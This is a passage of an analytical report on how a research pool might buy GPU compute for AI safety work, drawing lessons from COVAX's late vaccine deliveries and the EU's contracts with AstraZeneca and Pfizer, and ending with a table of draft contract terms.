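For most GPU rentals, *a* is probably small. Large private customers such as Anthropic already commit money in advance, as the vaccine donors did, and sellers such as CoreWeave order chips based on those contracts. A pool that prepays $20 million will usually get machines that the seller would have built for another tenant. If the limit is chip production or the time it takes to connect a site to the grid, more money mainly changes who gets the machines.

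The hold-up problem is also weaker for GPUs. A company that built a vaccine factory for poor countries had one main buyer to bargain with, but the owner of a GPU cluster can rent it to someone else if a pool offers too little. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a commitment doesn't help the donor when the supplier has nearly all the bargaining power. In a shortage, hard bargaining is a greater risk to the pool than to the seller.

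*a* could be larger if the pool chose a seller that could not otherwise build, such as a small cloud company that has a site and a power connection but too few signed customers to get a loan. Suppose a lender will finance a cluster of 1,000 GPUs only when customers have signed for 800, and the company has contracts for 700. If the pool signs for the last 100, all 1,000 GPUs get built because of it, so *a* is 10 and other buyers gain 900. If another customer would have signed a week later, *a* is about 0. A pool that thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the cluster depends on its contract should expect an *a* of about 0.5.

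Using machines that would otherwise stand idle has the same effect as adding new ones, since it takes compute from no one else. Some Asian data centres had idle machines in November 2026, after American export rules cut off their Chinese customers. The pool would increase the compute in use, though not the number of chips, and the opportunity would end when other tenants arrived.

A pool can ask a seller which machines it would install even without the order, and ask to see the lender's conditions. It should be sceptical of the answers, because a seller that wants the contract has an incentive to say that new capacity depends on the pool's money.

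## COVAX, the pooled buyer that was served late

A buyer can pay for new capacity and still lose the output to someone else. In 2020 COVAX, the pooled buyer for COVID-19 vaccines, helped pay for a bigger factory in India, but waited most of 2021 for the doses. It had planned to deliver 2 billion doses that year and delivered fewer than half, mostly in the last few months.

Gavi, which ran COVAX's purchasing, commissioned two outside evaluations. Cooper, Jain and colleagues' *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (2023) covers 2020 and 2021. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) covers the surplus that followed. Gavi called the first evaluation a "generally balanced critique" in its official response, *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study Summary*.

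### How the pool worked

Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, launched COVAX in April 2020. UNICEF handled most of the buying and shipping under contracts that Gavi negotiated. In all, 193 countries joined. Richer members paid for their own doses, and donors paid for doses for 92 poorer economies.

Nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work, so Gavi wanted contracts with many manufacturers. It planned to add a purchase guarantee open to all of them, like the pneumococcal commitment, but never set one up. Instead, it relied on a separate advance purchase agreement with each company.

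Paying members could choose a binding purchase or an optional one. Gavi's *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study Annexes* explain that a member choosing the optional purchase paid a small part of the cost up front and could later turn down the doses, leaving Gavi owing the manufacturer the rest. Gavi therefore couldn't use these members' promises to back contracts, although those promises made up much of the money it had raised by late 2020.

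A compute pool would have the same problem. Suppose ten research groups each want 20,000 GPU-hours, but six of them join with a right to withdraw. If the pool commits to buying all 200,000 hours at $2.40 each and the six leave, it owes $288,000 for hours nobody has agreed to use. Groups are most likely to leave when GPUs are cheap elsewhere, which is also when the pool would have the most trouble reselling the hours. COVAX's answer was to raise enough money from donors to pass unwanted doses to poorer members.

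WHO wrote the allocation rule. Each country would get doses in proportion to its population until every country could cover 20 percent of its people, and only then could any country get more. Members with optional purchases could order enough for up to 50 percent of their people, which many people considered unfair.

Until September 2021, the rule also ignored vaccines that members had bought elsewhere. COVAX allocated 270,000 doses to Britain for the second quarter of 2021, and by June about 60 percent of the British population had received a first dose. In many poor countries the figure was still below 10 percent at the end of the year. Gavi had legal obligations to its paying members and had never required them to disclose their other supplies. Some people involved also didn't want to penalise countries for finding vaccines on their own.

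Suppose a compute pool has 100 GPUs to divide between two equally large groups, one of which already rents 100 of its own. An equal split leaves the groups with 150 and 50. If the pool counts outside supply, it gives all 100 to the second group, so each group has 100. But then the first group gets nothing from the pool and has little reason to join, or to admit that it has other GPUs.

### Targets, contracts and deliveries

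At the end of 2020, Gavi was discussing up to 2 billion doses for 2021 with several manufacturers, but it had binding contracts for only 370 million. The table shows how contracts and deliveries grew. The April figure for contracts is the sum of the firm orders that Cooper and colleagues list.

| Date | Doses under contract | Doses delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 370 million | none |
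| Early April 2021 | about 750 million, plus options | 38 million |
| End of 2021 | 4.2 billion, including options | 957 million |
| End of 2023 | firm orders reduced from 2.2 billion to 1.4 billion | 1.98 billion |

The contract figures exclude donated doses and a large purchase that the American government arranged for COVAX. Donations made up about half of deliveries in 2021 and 47 percent of all doses COVAX shipped before it closed on 31 December 2023.

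The 2021 shortfall looks different when broken down by type of member. The rows do not quite add up to the totals Cooper and colleagues give.

| 2021 | Target | Delivered | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-financed members | 950 million | 833 million | 88% |
| Paying members | 950 million | about 110 million | 12% |
| Reserve for refugees and others outside national programmes | 50 million | 3.2 million | 6% |
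| Total | 2 billion | 957 million | 48% |

Most of the missing doses were meant for paying members, many of which had bought vaccines elsewhere. For poorer members, the main problem was delay. Deliveries were small and irregular for the first six months, rose slowly in the third quarter and jumped in the fourth. In Senegal, COVAX's doses arrived after many people had lost interest in being vaccinated.

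An annual total can hide late delivery. A compute pool that receives 88 percent of its GPU-hours by 31 December still serves its members badly if most of those hours arrive in November and the members needed them in March.

### One supplier and one government

COVAX's most important supplier was the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which had a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine. In 2020 Gavi ordered 200 million doses from it at $3 each and paid half the price, $300 million, in advance, with the Gates Foundation bearing the risk. The advance was meant to pay for extra capacity to supply poorer countries.

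In COVAX's first three allocation rounds, which covered January to May 2021, the Serum Institute was to supply 64 percent of the doses, AstraZeneca 30 percent and Pfizer 6 percent. The Serum Institute and AstraZeneca made the same vaccine, so COVAX depended on one company for most of its early supply and on one vaccine design for 94 percent of it.

In spring 2021 a deadly wave of COVID-19 hit India, and the government stopped vaccine exports. The second allocation round had included 161 million doses from the Serum Institute, but COVAX later cut that to 30 million. The company kept producing vaccine, and by October it had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's own vaccination programme. The advance payment had increased the world's vaccine supply, as Gavi intended, but for most of the year the extra doses went to people in India. This benefited them greatly, and India was itself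 a member of COVAX, but it left other poor countries with very little.

The evidence for this cause is strong, since the 131 million doses cut in a single round were more than three times what COVAX had delivered worldwide by early April. It is harder to say whether Gavi made a mistake. Cooper and colleagues consider the choice reasonable because no other company was clearly able and willing to supply as much in early 2021. But UNICEF had warned of an export ban in confidential memos, and COVAX did not approach the Indian government about the risk beforehand. An earlier agreement might have saved some of the doses, though few governments would have kept exporting vaccines during such a wave.

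From May to July, Gavi signed contracts with Moderna, Novavax, Johnson & Johnson and three Chinese companies. The contracts did not fill the gap in time because some of the vaccines lacked WHO approval and Moderna offered only small quantities for 2021.

A second supplier protects a pool only if the same event can't stop both. Two cloud companies with data centres in the same country must follow the same export rules, just as the American government's intervention in June 2026 affected both Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models.

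### Production problems and unready buyers

Some doses were late because companies couldn't make them or get them approved. Gavi had ordered 300 million doses of Novavax's vaccine from the Serum Institute, and the vaccine still had no approval when India stopped exports. AstraZeneca's own deliveries were slower than expected.

Buyers caused some of the delay. Countries had to accept legal liability for side effects before receiving vaccines. Pfizer's vaccine needed extremely cold storage, and in the March 2021 allocation round 65 of 87 donor-financed members failed the readiness checks that Pfizer required. Readiness still mattered at the end of 2021, when COVAX had delivered enough vaccine to give a first dose to 22 percent of people in low-income countries, but only 9 percent had received one from any source.

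These problems caused some delays, but nobody has estimated how many doses they held up. A company that is short of doses still has to choose which customers will wait, so production failures alone don't explain why COVAX received so little.

### Money that came after rich countries had signed

Rich countries signed vaccine contracts early. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. By August 2020 the American government had agreements with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if the vaccines succeeded. COVAX's only contract that August was with the Serum Institute.

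COVAX had much less money to spend. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion for poorer members, but only $400 million had arrived, because many governments needed their parliaments' approval to pay. Gavi had healthy reserves, but its finance committee refused to put them at risk and didn't allow pledges to back contracts until January 2021.

The evaluators' documents differ on how much the lack of cash mattered. The main report concludes that it is unclear whether it substantially delayed contracts or reduced supply. Some senior insiders said it had never held up a finished deal, while others insisted it was a real constraint. Gavi's annexes conclude more firmly that the finance committee's caution materially affected COVAX's ability to place large early orders.

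The main report's view is more convincing on deliveries in 2021. Gavi signed its contracts with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson months after it had substantial funds, so something else was slowing those deals. With money in mid-2020, COVAX would probably have signed more contracts early, but it would still have been bidding against much richer governments. Agarwal and Reed, in a 2022 working paper that Cooper and colleagues cite, found that the signing date best predicted when a buyer received its vaccines, though their analysis did not include COVAX.

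### Members who bought elsewhere

COVAX's designers expected its size to give it bargaining power. They knew that rich countries would buy some vaccines directly, but hoped that many would also buy through COVAX in case the vaccines they had chosen failed. But before the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had said they would not take part in the joint purchase. Many countries that joined also made large separate deals. By the end of 2021, paying members had received only 2.1 percent of their doses from COVAX.

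These members' money arrived before most of the donors' money and paid for most of Gavi's first order from Pfizer, and their fees covered most of COVAX's running costs. But a manufacturer had little reason to offer COVAX good terms to win customers that were already ordering from it directly.

Late deliveries then led more members to look for other suppliers, which further weakened COVAX's bargaining position. The separate deals were therefore partly a cause of the shortage and partly a result of it. Early purchases by rich countries did more damage than later ones by poorer members because they took up much of the supply available in the first half of 2021.

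A compute pool could have the same problem if its largest members keep their own accounts with the pool's cloud provider. The pool may claim to represent 200,000 GPU-hours of demand, but if members have already ordered 150,000 of them directly, a deal with the pool would add only 50,000 to the provider's sales.

### Whom the manufacturers served first

COVAX's contracts generally stated a price and a quantity, but few had enforceable delivery dates. Many had only an indicative delivery schedule, and some had penalties for extreme failures. In 2020 manufacturers couldn't reliably predict when they would have doses, so they had good reason to refuse firm dates.

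Suppose a company can make 100 million doses a month and has sold 300 million to rich countries and 100 million to COVAX. If COVAX's contract has no delivery dates, the company can supply the rich countries for the first three months and COVAX in the fourth without breaching that contract. The European Union tried to enforce its place in the queue by suing AstraZeneca.

Many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that manufacturers had put COVAX at the back of the queue. No company admitted this, and their delivery queues were not public. Manufacturers did have a financial motive, since COVAX paid Pfizer an estimated $6.75 a dose, compared with an average of $20.85 for high-income countries. COVAX's average price across all vaccines in 2021 was $5.79, and it generally got the lowest prices on the market for donor-financed members. Cooper and colleagues think these low prices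 may have lowered its priority.

The strongest evidence comes from Pfizer. In January 2021 it agreed to sell COVAX 40 million doses. In June the American government arranged for COVAX to receive 500 million, including 200 million between August and December. The United States appears to have given Gavi $2 billion towards 300 million of the doses it arranged that year, or $6.67 each, about what COVAX was already paying. If that is right, a more powerful buyer got COVAX far more doses at a similar price. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Pfizer was making more vaccine by June, and some people said that Gavi had kept its first order small because the vaccine needed cold storage.

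The evidence suggests that India's export halt was the largest immediate cause of the shortage and that competition from rich countries was the main reason COVAX couldn't replace the lost doses. COVAX's contracts also lacked delivery dates, so it could do little when companies supplied other buyers first. Late funding probably mattered less than COVAX's supporters often suggest.

### From shortage to surplus

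By early 2022 COVAX had access to up to 4 billion doses, almost 3 billion of which could be delivered by the middle of the year, but demand was already falling. In February COVAX began to allocate doses according to what countries asked for, but their forecasts were often wrong. From August countries could order when they needed more.

More than half of the supply Gavi had secured was in options, which were rights to buy that it could now let lapse. The firm orders were harder to cancel, but RTI International reports that Gavi persuaded manufacturers to reduce them from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion, sometimes before the companies had made the vaccine. At the average price for 2021, the 800 million cancelled doses would have cost about $4.6 billion, though the saving depends on what Gavi conceded in return.

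Gavi reached these agreements company by company. Moderna accepted a revised contract that included access to vaccines for new variants, and Novavax and Gavi eventually settled over their 2021 agreement, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*.

Gavi also added to its surplus by continuing to accept donated doses in 2022. It wanted to keep donors happy, reduce waste in rich countries and get more of the mRNA vaccines (the type made by Pfizer and Moderna) that many countries preferred. But each donated dose a country used meant Gavi could supply one fewer from its own orders. About 9 percent of COVAX's doses went to waste before they reached any country.

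Buying too much was a sensible risk in mid-2021, when another supplier could have failed or a new variant could have raised demand. Still, some people interviewed for RTI International's evaluation wondered whether manufacturers would trust a similar buyer in the next pandemic. A company that expects its customer to renegotiate may ask for a larger prepayment or serve other buyers first.

COVAX also had billions of dollars left unspent, according to a September 2023 report in The Lancet cited in Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*. Gavi put $2.49 billion from the fund for poorer members to other uses. Some people in its partner organisations thought Gavi should have consulted them and the countries more before deciding.

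### The cases for and against COVAX

COVAX's defenders point to what it delivered. By October 2023, 1.76 billion of its 1.97 billion doses had gone to donor-financed members, according to Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023). Gavi's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023) credits COVAX with preventing 2.7 million deaths in these countries and helping poorer members reach two-dose coverage of 57 percent, compared with 67 percent worldwide.

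The estimate that COVAX averted 2.7 million deaths comes from a model. An analysis on Gavi's website cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines from all sources averted 13.3 million deaths in the 92 eligible economies by the end of 2022, about five times as many. The larger figure includes India, which got most of its doses directly from its own manufacturers.

COVAX also started quickly compared with earlier vaccine rollouts, which had often taken years to reach poor countries. Its first international delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating. The poorest countries often had no good alternative. COVAX supplied 79 percent of the doses that low-income members received in 2021. Guinea, Mozambique, Rwanda and Somalia also signed their own deals, but COVAX's doses arrived first and in larger numbers.

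Critics judge COVAX against its promise of equal access. In December 2021 MSF called it "a broken promise to the world". Vaccination rates that year closely followed national income. Late doses were less useful because the virus had already spread and public interest had faded. Poorer countries had little say in the original design, while donors and drug companies had a lot.

Many critics also wanted COVAX to make companies share their technology. Brazil shows that this could work. Its government spent about $350 million to help a public manufacturer make AstraZeneca's vaccine, and such arrangements provided 55 percent of the country's doses in 2021. But Brazil already had capable manufacturers, and the process was slow. COVAX probably lacked the power to force such terms on companies that could sell every dose to someone else.

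The two sides partly answer different questions. COVAX almost certainly did more for the poorest countries than they could have done alone, but it failed to get them vaccines at the same time as rich countries. That failure was largely outside its control, but Gavi made it harder to see. For most of 2021, Gavi avoided publicly criticising the governments and manufacturers that were holding up COVAX's supply, and kept sending members optimistic forecasts. It depended on those governments for money and on the manufacturers for vaccines, much as outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access. Cooper and colleagues consider Gavi's silence a missed opportunity, since public pressure was one of the few tools it had when a delivery was late.

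## The European Union's vaccine contracts, from shortfall to surplus

The European Union could sue over late vaccine deliveries, and did in 2021, while COVAX could do little except complain in public. From August 2020 to November 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers on behalf of all 27 member countries. The contracts covered up to 4.6 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine at an expected cost of about €71 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors' report *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Under the first contract, AstraZeneca delivered about a third of the doses on time. The largest contract, with Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, committed some countries to more vaccine than they wanted.

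### The AstraZeneca contract

The European Commission signed its *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca on 27 August 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The agreement covers 300 million doses, with an option on 100 million more, and AstraZeneca agreed to sell them at cost. The Commission blacked out the estimated cost of €870 million (€2.90 a dose) before publishing the text, but left it in the file's bookmarks.

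The Commission agreed to pay €336 million of this up front, two-thirds within five working days and the rest after AstraZeneca showed how it had used the first payment. Member countries would pay for filling and packaging. If costs exceeded the estimate by 20 percent or more, the two sides would agree on a solution, which could mean a higher price or fewer doses. Neither the price nor the volume was therefore completely fixed, although the order looked like a fixed-volume contract.

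AstraZeneca promised only to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make the doses in the EU and to deliver them once the EU had authorised the vaccine. The contract defines this as the effort that a company of similar size and resources would make, considering the urgent need for a vaccine and its safety and efficacy. The definition does not cover low output at a factory or how to divide scarce doses among customers.

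The delivery schedule was an estimate, and the two sides still had to agree on final dates. Most of the dates are redacted in the version that the European Commission released. EU Reporter quotes an official who said that the company requested nearly all the redactions. DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays* reports that AstraZeneca had originally committed to deliver all 300 million doses between December 2020 and the end of June 2021.

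The contract also required AstraZeneca to use its best reasonable efforts to manufacture the vaccine in the EU, which for this clause included the United Kingdom. An annex listed the planned manufacturing sites. Two sites, Halix in the Netherlands and one in Oxford, later mattered in court.

AstraZeneca also guaranteed that it had no obligation to anyone else that would impede "the complete fulfillment" of the contract. It excuses delays caused by competing agreements that the Commission or a member country had signed, but has no such provision for deals with other governments.

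The remedies for late delivery were weak. Buyers could suspend payment for doses that missed a firm delivery date, and the Commission could end the contract after a serious breach if AstraZeneca failed to fix it. Neither remedy would get anyone vaccinated sooner, and a buyer that ended the contract in a shortage would also lose its claim to later doses.

### The shortfall

On 4 December 2020 AstraZeneca told the Commission that it would miss its first-quarter target. The table combines figures from the auditors and DW. The second-quarter delivery figure is the Commission's forecast from the time of the lawsuit, and it is consistent with the auditors' finding that AstraZeneca had delivered a third of the agreed volume by the end of June.

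| 2021 | Promised | Delivered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 120 million | 30 million | 25% |
| Second quarter | 180 million | about 70 million | 39% |
| Total | 300 million | about 100 million | 33% |

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen also delivered only a third of its doses by the end of June. The Commission did not sue Janssen, which had told it about its production problems and efforts to solve them, but it considered AstraZeneca's explanations incomplete and invalid. Extra deliveries from Pfizer eventually filled the gap, but in the first half of the year the EU vaccinated its people more slowly than Britain or the United States.

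### Efforts, low yields and the British order

In January 2021 AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told an Italian newspaper that the company had "no obligations, just best efforts". The contract's introduction states that AstraZeneca "will supply" the doses, but the delivery clause requires the company only to make efforts to deliver them. Green (2021), in *What the AstraZeneca agreement actually says*, explains that a false statement in a contract's introduction does not automatically give the other side a remedy, at least in English law, although it can affect how a court reads the rest of the contract.

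A duty to make an effort is still binding. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that the orders were binding and that AstraZeneca had promised no other obligation would prevent it from filling them. The Brussels Times' *‘Binding and crystal-clear’: EU and AstraZeneca publish vaccine contract* cites David Greene, president of the Law Society, who thought diverting supplies from the EU to other customers could breach the efforts clause.

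Cells at AstraZeneca's plant in Seneffe, Belgium, were yielding less vaccine than expected. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* notes that the EU's contract with CureVac listed yield as a factor in judging the company's efforts, while its contract with AstraZeneca did not. The Commission could argue from this that AstraZeneca had accepted the risk of low yields, and AstraZeneca could reply that any similar company might have had the same trouble. But poor yields in Belgium could not explain why working plants elsewhere were not supplying the EU.

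AstraZeneca also argued that Britain had signed first. This was wrong for the final contracts, since the British one is dated 28 August 2020, a day after the EU's. LSE's *Has the UK really outperformed the EU on COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021) makes this point and also questions whether the order of signing matters.

Britain had started earlier, though. The Tony Blair Institute's *EU and UK's AstraZeneca tug of war* reports that Britain committed £65 million in April 2020 and reached a binding agreement in May for its own supply chain. The British contract also refers to a licence from May 2020 that recorded a plan to supply Britain. This history helps explain why AstraZeneca served Britain first, but it weakens the company's legal position, because if AstraZeneca already owed Britain the output of certain plants in May, it should not have promised the EU in August that it had no conflicting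 obligations.

The two sides could also read the manufacturing clauses differently. The clause on the first 300 million doses required efforts to make them "within the EU", and only the separate clause on manufacturing sites counted Britain as part of the EU. AstraZeneca could argue that it never had to use British plants for the EU's first doses. *The EU AstraZeneca contract dispute* (City, University of London, 2021) cites some commentators who suggested that the Commission had deliberately avoided relying on British plants during the Brexit negotiations. The Commission's better argument was that the clause on sites would have had little purpose if British plants did not have to supply the EU.

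The EU and Britain also disagreed about how their contracts required scarce doses to be shared when production fell short. The EU thought all customers should receive proportionally less, while Britain thought its contract entitled it to preferential supply. The Conversation's *Did the UK outsmart the EU over AstraZeneca vaccines* concluded that both had a legal case.

### The British contract compared

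The UK government's *Supply Agreement for AZD1222* (2020; AZD1222 is the vaccine's code name) defines "best reasonable efforts" in almost the same words as the EU contract, though the two contracts differ in other clauses. Early reports that Britain had avoided this vague term were mistaken.

| | EU contract | British contract |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | best reasonable efforts, estimated schedule | best reasonable efforts to keep to the schedule |
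| Shortage | AstraZeneca reports serious supply difficulties | AstraZeneca reports the problem and uses best reasonable efforts to keep filling the British order |
| Late delivery | buyers suspend payment; Commission can end the contract for serious breach | government can end the contract if an instalment is later than a set limit |
| Production | in the EU or Britain where possible, elsewhere if faster | a British supply chain, with a deadline for getting it ready |
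| Governing law | Belgian | English |

The shortage clause probably helped Britain more than the right to end the contract did, because it set out what AstraZeneca's managers should aim for when they had too few doses. The EU contract had no similar instruction. The British supply chain also helped, because a government can more easily check that a particular plant is working for it than that a global company is trying hard.

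The European Court of Auditors found that four of Britain's first five vaccine contracts gave the country some priority, but none had penalties for late delivery. One contract limited this priority to the first doses ordered, and another to doses made in Britain.

The American government had stronger powers. Under the Defense Production Act, it could give manufacturers' orders for materials priority over other customers' orders. Five of its six vaccine agreements also placed officials inside the factories, where they could see problems developing. The EU had no equivalent of either. It could block vaccine exports from the end of January 2021, but it blocked only one shipment.

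### The ruling and the settlement

The Commission took AstraZeneca to court in Brussels, first in March 2021 for late delivery and again in April for faster delivery and compensation. It wanted another 90 million doses by the end of June, which, with the 30 million delivered in the first quarter, would have made up the 120 million due by the end of March. It also asked for €10 per dose for each day of delay. AstraZeneca's deliveries suggest it was 20 million doses short at the end of June, which would have cost it €200 million a day.

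On 18 June the court ordered much less. AstraZeneca had to deliver 15 million doses by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September, or pay €10 for each missing dose (Euronews, 2021), charged once rather than daily.

The order was easy to meet because the 50 million doses included those AstraZeneca had delivered since March. According to DW, the company had already supplied 70 million of the 80.2 million doses due by late September. That left more than three months to deliver about 10 million more. Agence Europe's *Court recognises AstraZeneca's violations of advance purchase agreement with European Commission* reports that the company expected to pass 80.2 million by the end of June.

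The Commission did better on whether AstraZeneca had made the efforts the contract required. The court ruled that the company had intentionally breached the contract by not using the Halix and Oxford sites for the EU, a choice that gave Britain priority. But American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe* carries a company statement stressing that the court had given the EU no exclusive or priority right over other customers, and had recognised how much AstraZeneca's production difficulties contributed to the delay.

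These findings are compatible. The EU had no right to be served first, but AstraZeneca could not reserve usable plants for another customer while it failed to deliver to the EU. An efforts clause is easier to enforce when the buyer can identify a specific step that the seller could have taken but chose not to. For a compute pool, that step might be supplying capacity from a working data centre that the seller had kept for someone else.

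The EU and AstraZeneca settled on 3 September 2021. The Law Society of Ireland's *Deal ends legal row between EU and AstraZeneca* (2021) reports a new schedule of 135 million doses by the end of 2021 and 65 million by the end of March 2022. AstraZeneca would give a rebate of 10 percent on doses one month late, 25 percent on doses two months late and 40 percent on doses three months late, up to a cap. At the estimated price of €2.90 a dose, the 40 percent rebate would be €1.16 a dose, compared with the €10 a dose that the court had set.

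The settlement gave the EU firmer delivery dates and preset rebates for late doses, both of which the original contract lacked. It also secured the full 300 million doses, although the last ones would arrive up to nine months late. In return, the Commission dropped all its claims for compensation. AstraZeneca gained more time and faced modest rebates instead of the threat of large fines. The deal came in the week when the EU reached its mark of 70 percent of adults fully vaccinated, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021), so the missing doses were worth less to the EU than they had been in spring.

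The lawsuit probably produced few extra doses. The court required AstraZeneca to deliver little more than it already expected to, though the threat of a ruling may have sped up deliveries in the second quarter.

### What the auditors found

The EU started buying later than Britain and the United States. It set up its purchasing board on 18 June 2020, two months after Britain created its vaccine taskforce and a month after the United States announced its programme. The auditors also criticised how the EU assessed suppliers. About 40 percent of the points in its tenders were for production capacity, but the scores only weakly matched later deliveries. All six companies that signed in 2020 got at least half marks on every criterion.

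The EU's negotiators agreed on the main terms before they invited formal bids, and they had not examined the companies' supply networks. The British and American teams included supply-chain experts, but the EU did not set up a taskforce on production until February 2021. It assessed four manufacturers in detail, but finished all except one of the assessments only days before the contracts were signed, too late to affect the terms.

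The auditors' overall verdict was still fairly positive. By the end of 2021, manufacturers had delivered almost 952 million doses to the EU, and 80 percent of adults were fully vaccinated. The Commission had ordered several types of vaccine from different companies, so AstraZeneca's failure slowed the campaign but did not stop it.

Later contracts also had better terms. Four of the newer ones gave discounts for late deliveries, and three barred manufacturers from commitments that would prevent them from supplying the EU. Two contracts signed in 2021 gave the EU stronger priority, with penalties, but only from 2022. None of the eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave the EU priority if world demand exceeded supply.

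### The Pfizer contract

On 19 May 2021, while its case against AstraZeneca was still in court, the Commission signed its third contract with Pfizer and BioNTech. The contract committed the EU to buying 900 million doses in 2022 and 2023, with an option on 900 million more. The EU has about 450 million people, so the firm order was enough for two doses each and the option for another two. The auditors put the average price across the EU's contracts at about €15 a dose, and at that price the firm order would cost €13.5 billion.

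The Commission told the auditors that it relied on Pfizer because the company could supply the EU dependably. In May 2021 this was a sensible reason to buy more from Pfizer, since other suppliers were late and nobody knew how many boosters people would need. But it does not explain why the EU committed firmly to buying half of such a large order. Von der Leyen conducted the preliminary talks herself, without the usual negotiating team, and the Commission gave the auditors no information about those talks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Pfizer refused a smaller firm order or the Commission never asked for one.

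The EU had ordered these doses to avoid another shortage, but by the time most of them were due, most adults had been vaccinated and fewer people wanted boosters. In May 2023 the Commission and the companies amended the contract to reduce the number of doses that countries had to buy, with a fee for cancelled doses, and to give countries longer to take deliveries.

Poland had stopped accepting deliveries in 2022, citing the war in neighbouring Ukraine, and did not join the amendment. Pfizer sued Poland in Brussels in 2023 over the doses it had refused, and also sued Hungary.

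Pfizer could pursue individual countries because the Commission negotiated the contracts but the member countries ordered and paid for the vaccines. Under the AstraZeneca contract, a country had five working days to opt out after the Commission announced the terms of a planned purchase. A country that did not opt out had to buy its allotted share. COVAX had let some members decline their doses and leave Gavi to pay for them, but each EU country remained responsible for its own share.

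A compute pool could make its members liable in the same way, but a research group that lost its funding might then face a lawsuit it could not afford.

### What an option is worth

An option protects a buyer against falling demand, but the seller may charge for it. Suppose a dose costs *p* and the buyer will need it with probability *q*. A firm order costs *p* whether or not the buyer needs the dose. An option with an upfront fee *f* has an expected cost of *f* + *qp*, because the buyer pays the full price only if it needs the dose. The option is therefore cheaper if

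*f* < (1 − *q*)*p*.

When a dose costs €15 and the buyer has a 60 percent chance of needing it, an option to buy it is worth paying for if the fee is below €6. This assumes that the seller can deliver on request and that unwanted doses have no resale value. Under a similar arrangement with the EU, Sanofi and GSK received a down payment for an option on up to 300 million doses, and countries had no obligation to take any.

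An option to buy more is much less useful in a shortage. AstraZeneca did not have to supply the EU's 100 million optional doses until it had delivered the first 300 million, so exercising the option in spring 2021 would only have added doses to the end of an order that was already late.

### Clauses for a shortage and clauses for a surplus

The AstraZeneca contract also had terms for unwanted vaccine, but these terms attracted little attention while doses were scarce. Countries could donate surplus doses to poorer countries or resell them, without profit, to other European countries that accepted the contract's terms. A country that did not accept a delivery had to pay for storage. If AstraZeneca stopped storing the doses, it could sell them to someone else or destroy them at that country's expense.

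The table compares how the main terms affected a buyer in each situation.

| Term | Shortage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm volume | gives the buyer a claim, but not early delivery | buyer pays for unwanted doses |
| Firm delivery dates | show when the seller is late | oblige the buyer to take doses on time |
| Best-efforts clause | makes late delivery hard to prove as a breach | has little effect |
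| Priority | can move the buyer ahead of others | has little value |
| Penalties for late delivery | give the seller a reason to hurry | have little value |
| Option to buy more | helps only if the seller has spare doses | lets the buyer stop at the firm order |
| Right to resell or donate | has little use | helps if someone else wants the doses |
| Right to cancel or postpone | may cost the buyer its place | reduces or delays the bill |

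Resale works badly as the only way to get rid of excess vaccines or rented GPU time, because other buyers often have a surplus at the same time.

The EU fixed the weaknesses that had hurt it in early 2021, but some of the new protections came too late to help. Its strongest priority clauses took effect in 2022, when the Commission was already helping countries postpone deliveries they did not need.

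## Terms for a pooled compute contract

Suppose a safety research pool has $8 million for the coming year, and GPUs rent for $4 an hour. It can afford 2 million GPU-hours, enough for about 100 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. The table lists ten terms the pool could ask a cloud company for and the case that suggests each. A buyer this small is unlikely to get all ten. In a shortage, it most needs priority and firm delivery dates.

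| Clause | Draft term | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 2 million H100-hours at $4 each | Genesis Mission pledges, which nobody can convert into GPU-hours |
| Replacement | newer chips count according to how fast they run the members' own jobs | OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly got the company's oldest hardware |
| Schedule | 500,000 hours a quarter | COVAX's late deliveries in 2021 |
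| Priority | seller fills the pool's order first and limits how many orders share that rank | Britain's contract with AstraZeneca |
| Reports | an auditor checks what share of other customers' orders the seller filled | COVAX, which could not see manufacturers' queues |
| Make-good capacity | seller supplies missing hours within 60 days, or pays cash if the pool prefers | CoreWeave's delayed data centre |
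| Damages | market price minus contract price, plus 50 cents, for each missing hour | Google's contract with SpaceX, which only lowered the fee |
| Resale | pool can pass unused hours to other nonprofit researchers at cost | the EU's surplus vaccines |
| Government suspension | pool pays nothing while access is off and can leave after 30 days | the June 2026 order against Anthropic |
| Independence | seller can ask the pool to remove confidential details but can't block publication | evaluators who depend on developers' goodwill |

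### Units, newer chips and dates

The contract should state the purchase in hours on a named chip, because members plan their experiments in hours. Model access is better measured in tokens, and the contract for it also needs a rate limit. At $125 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, $8 million buys 64 billion output tokens. A pool limited to 100,000 tokens a minute would need 444 days of continuous use to get through them, which is longer than a one-year contract.

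A seller may want to deliver newer chips than the H100s it promised. That can suit both sides if the contract sets an exchange rate. If a B200 finishes the members' jobs in half the time, 500,000 B200-hours would replace 1 million H100-hours. Timing the members' jobs is more reliable than comparing peak speeds, which few experiments reach. The pool should be able to refuse a swap in the middle of an experiment.

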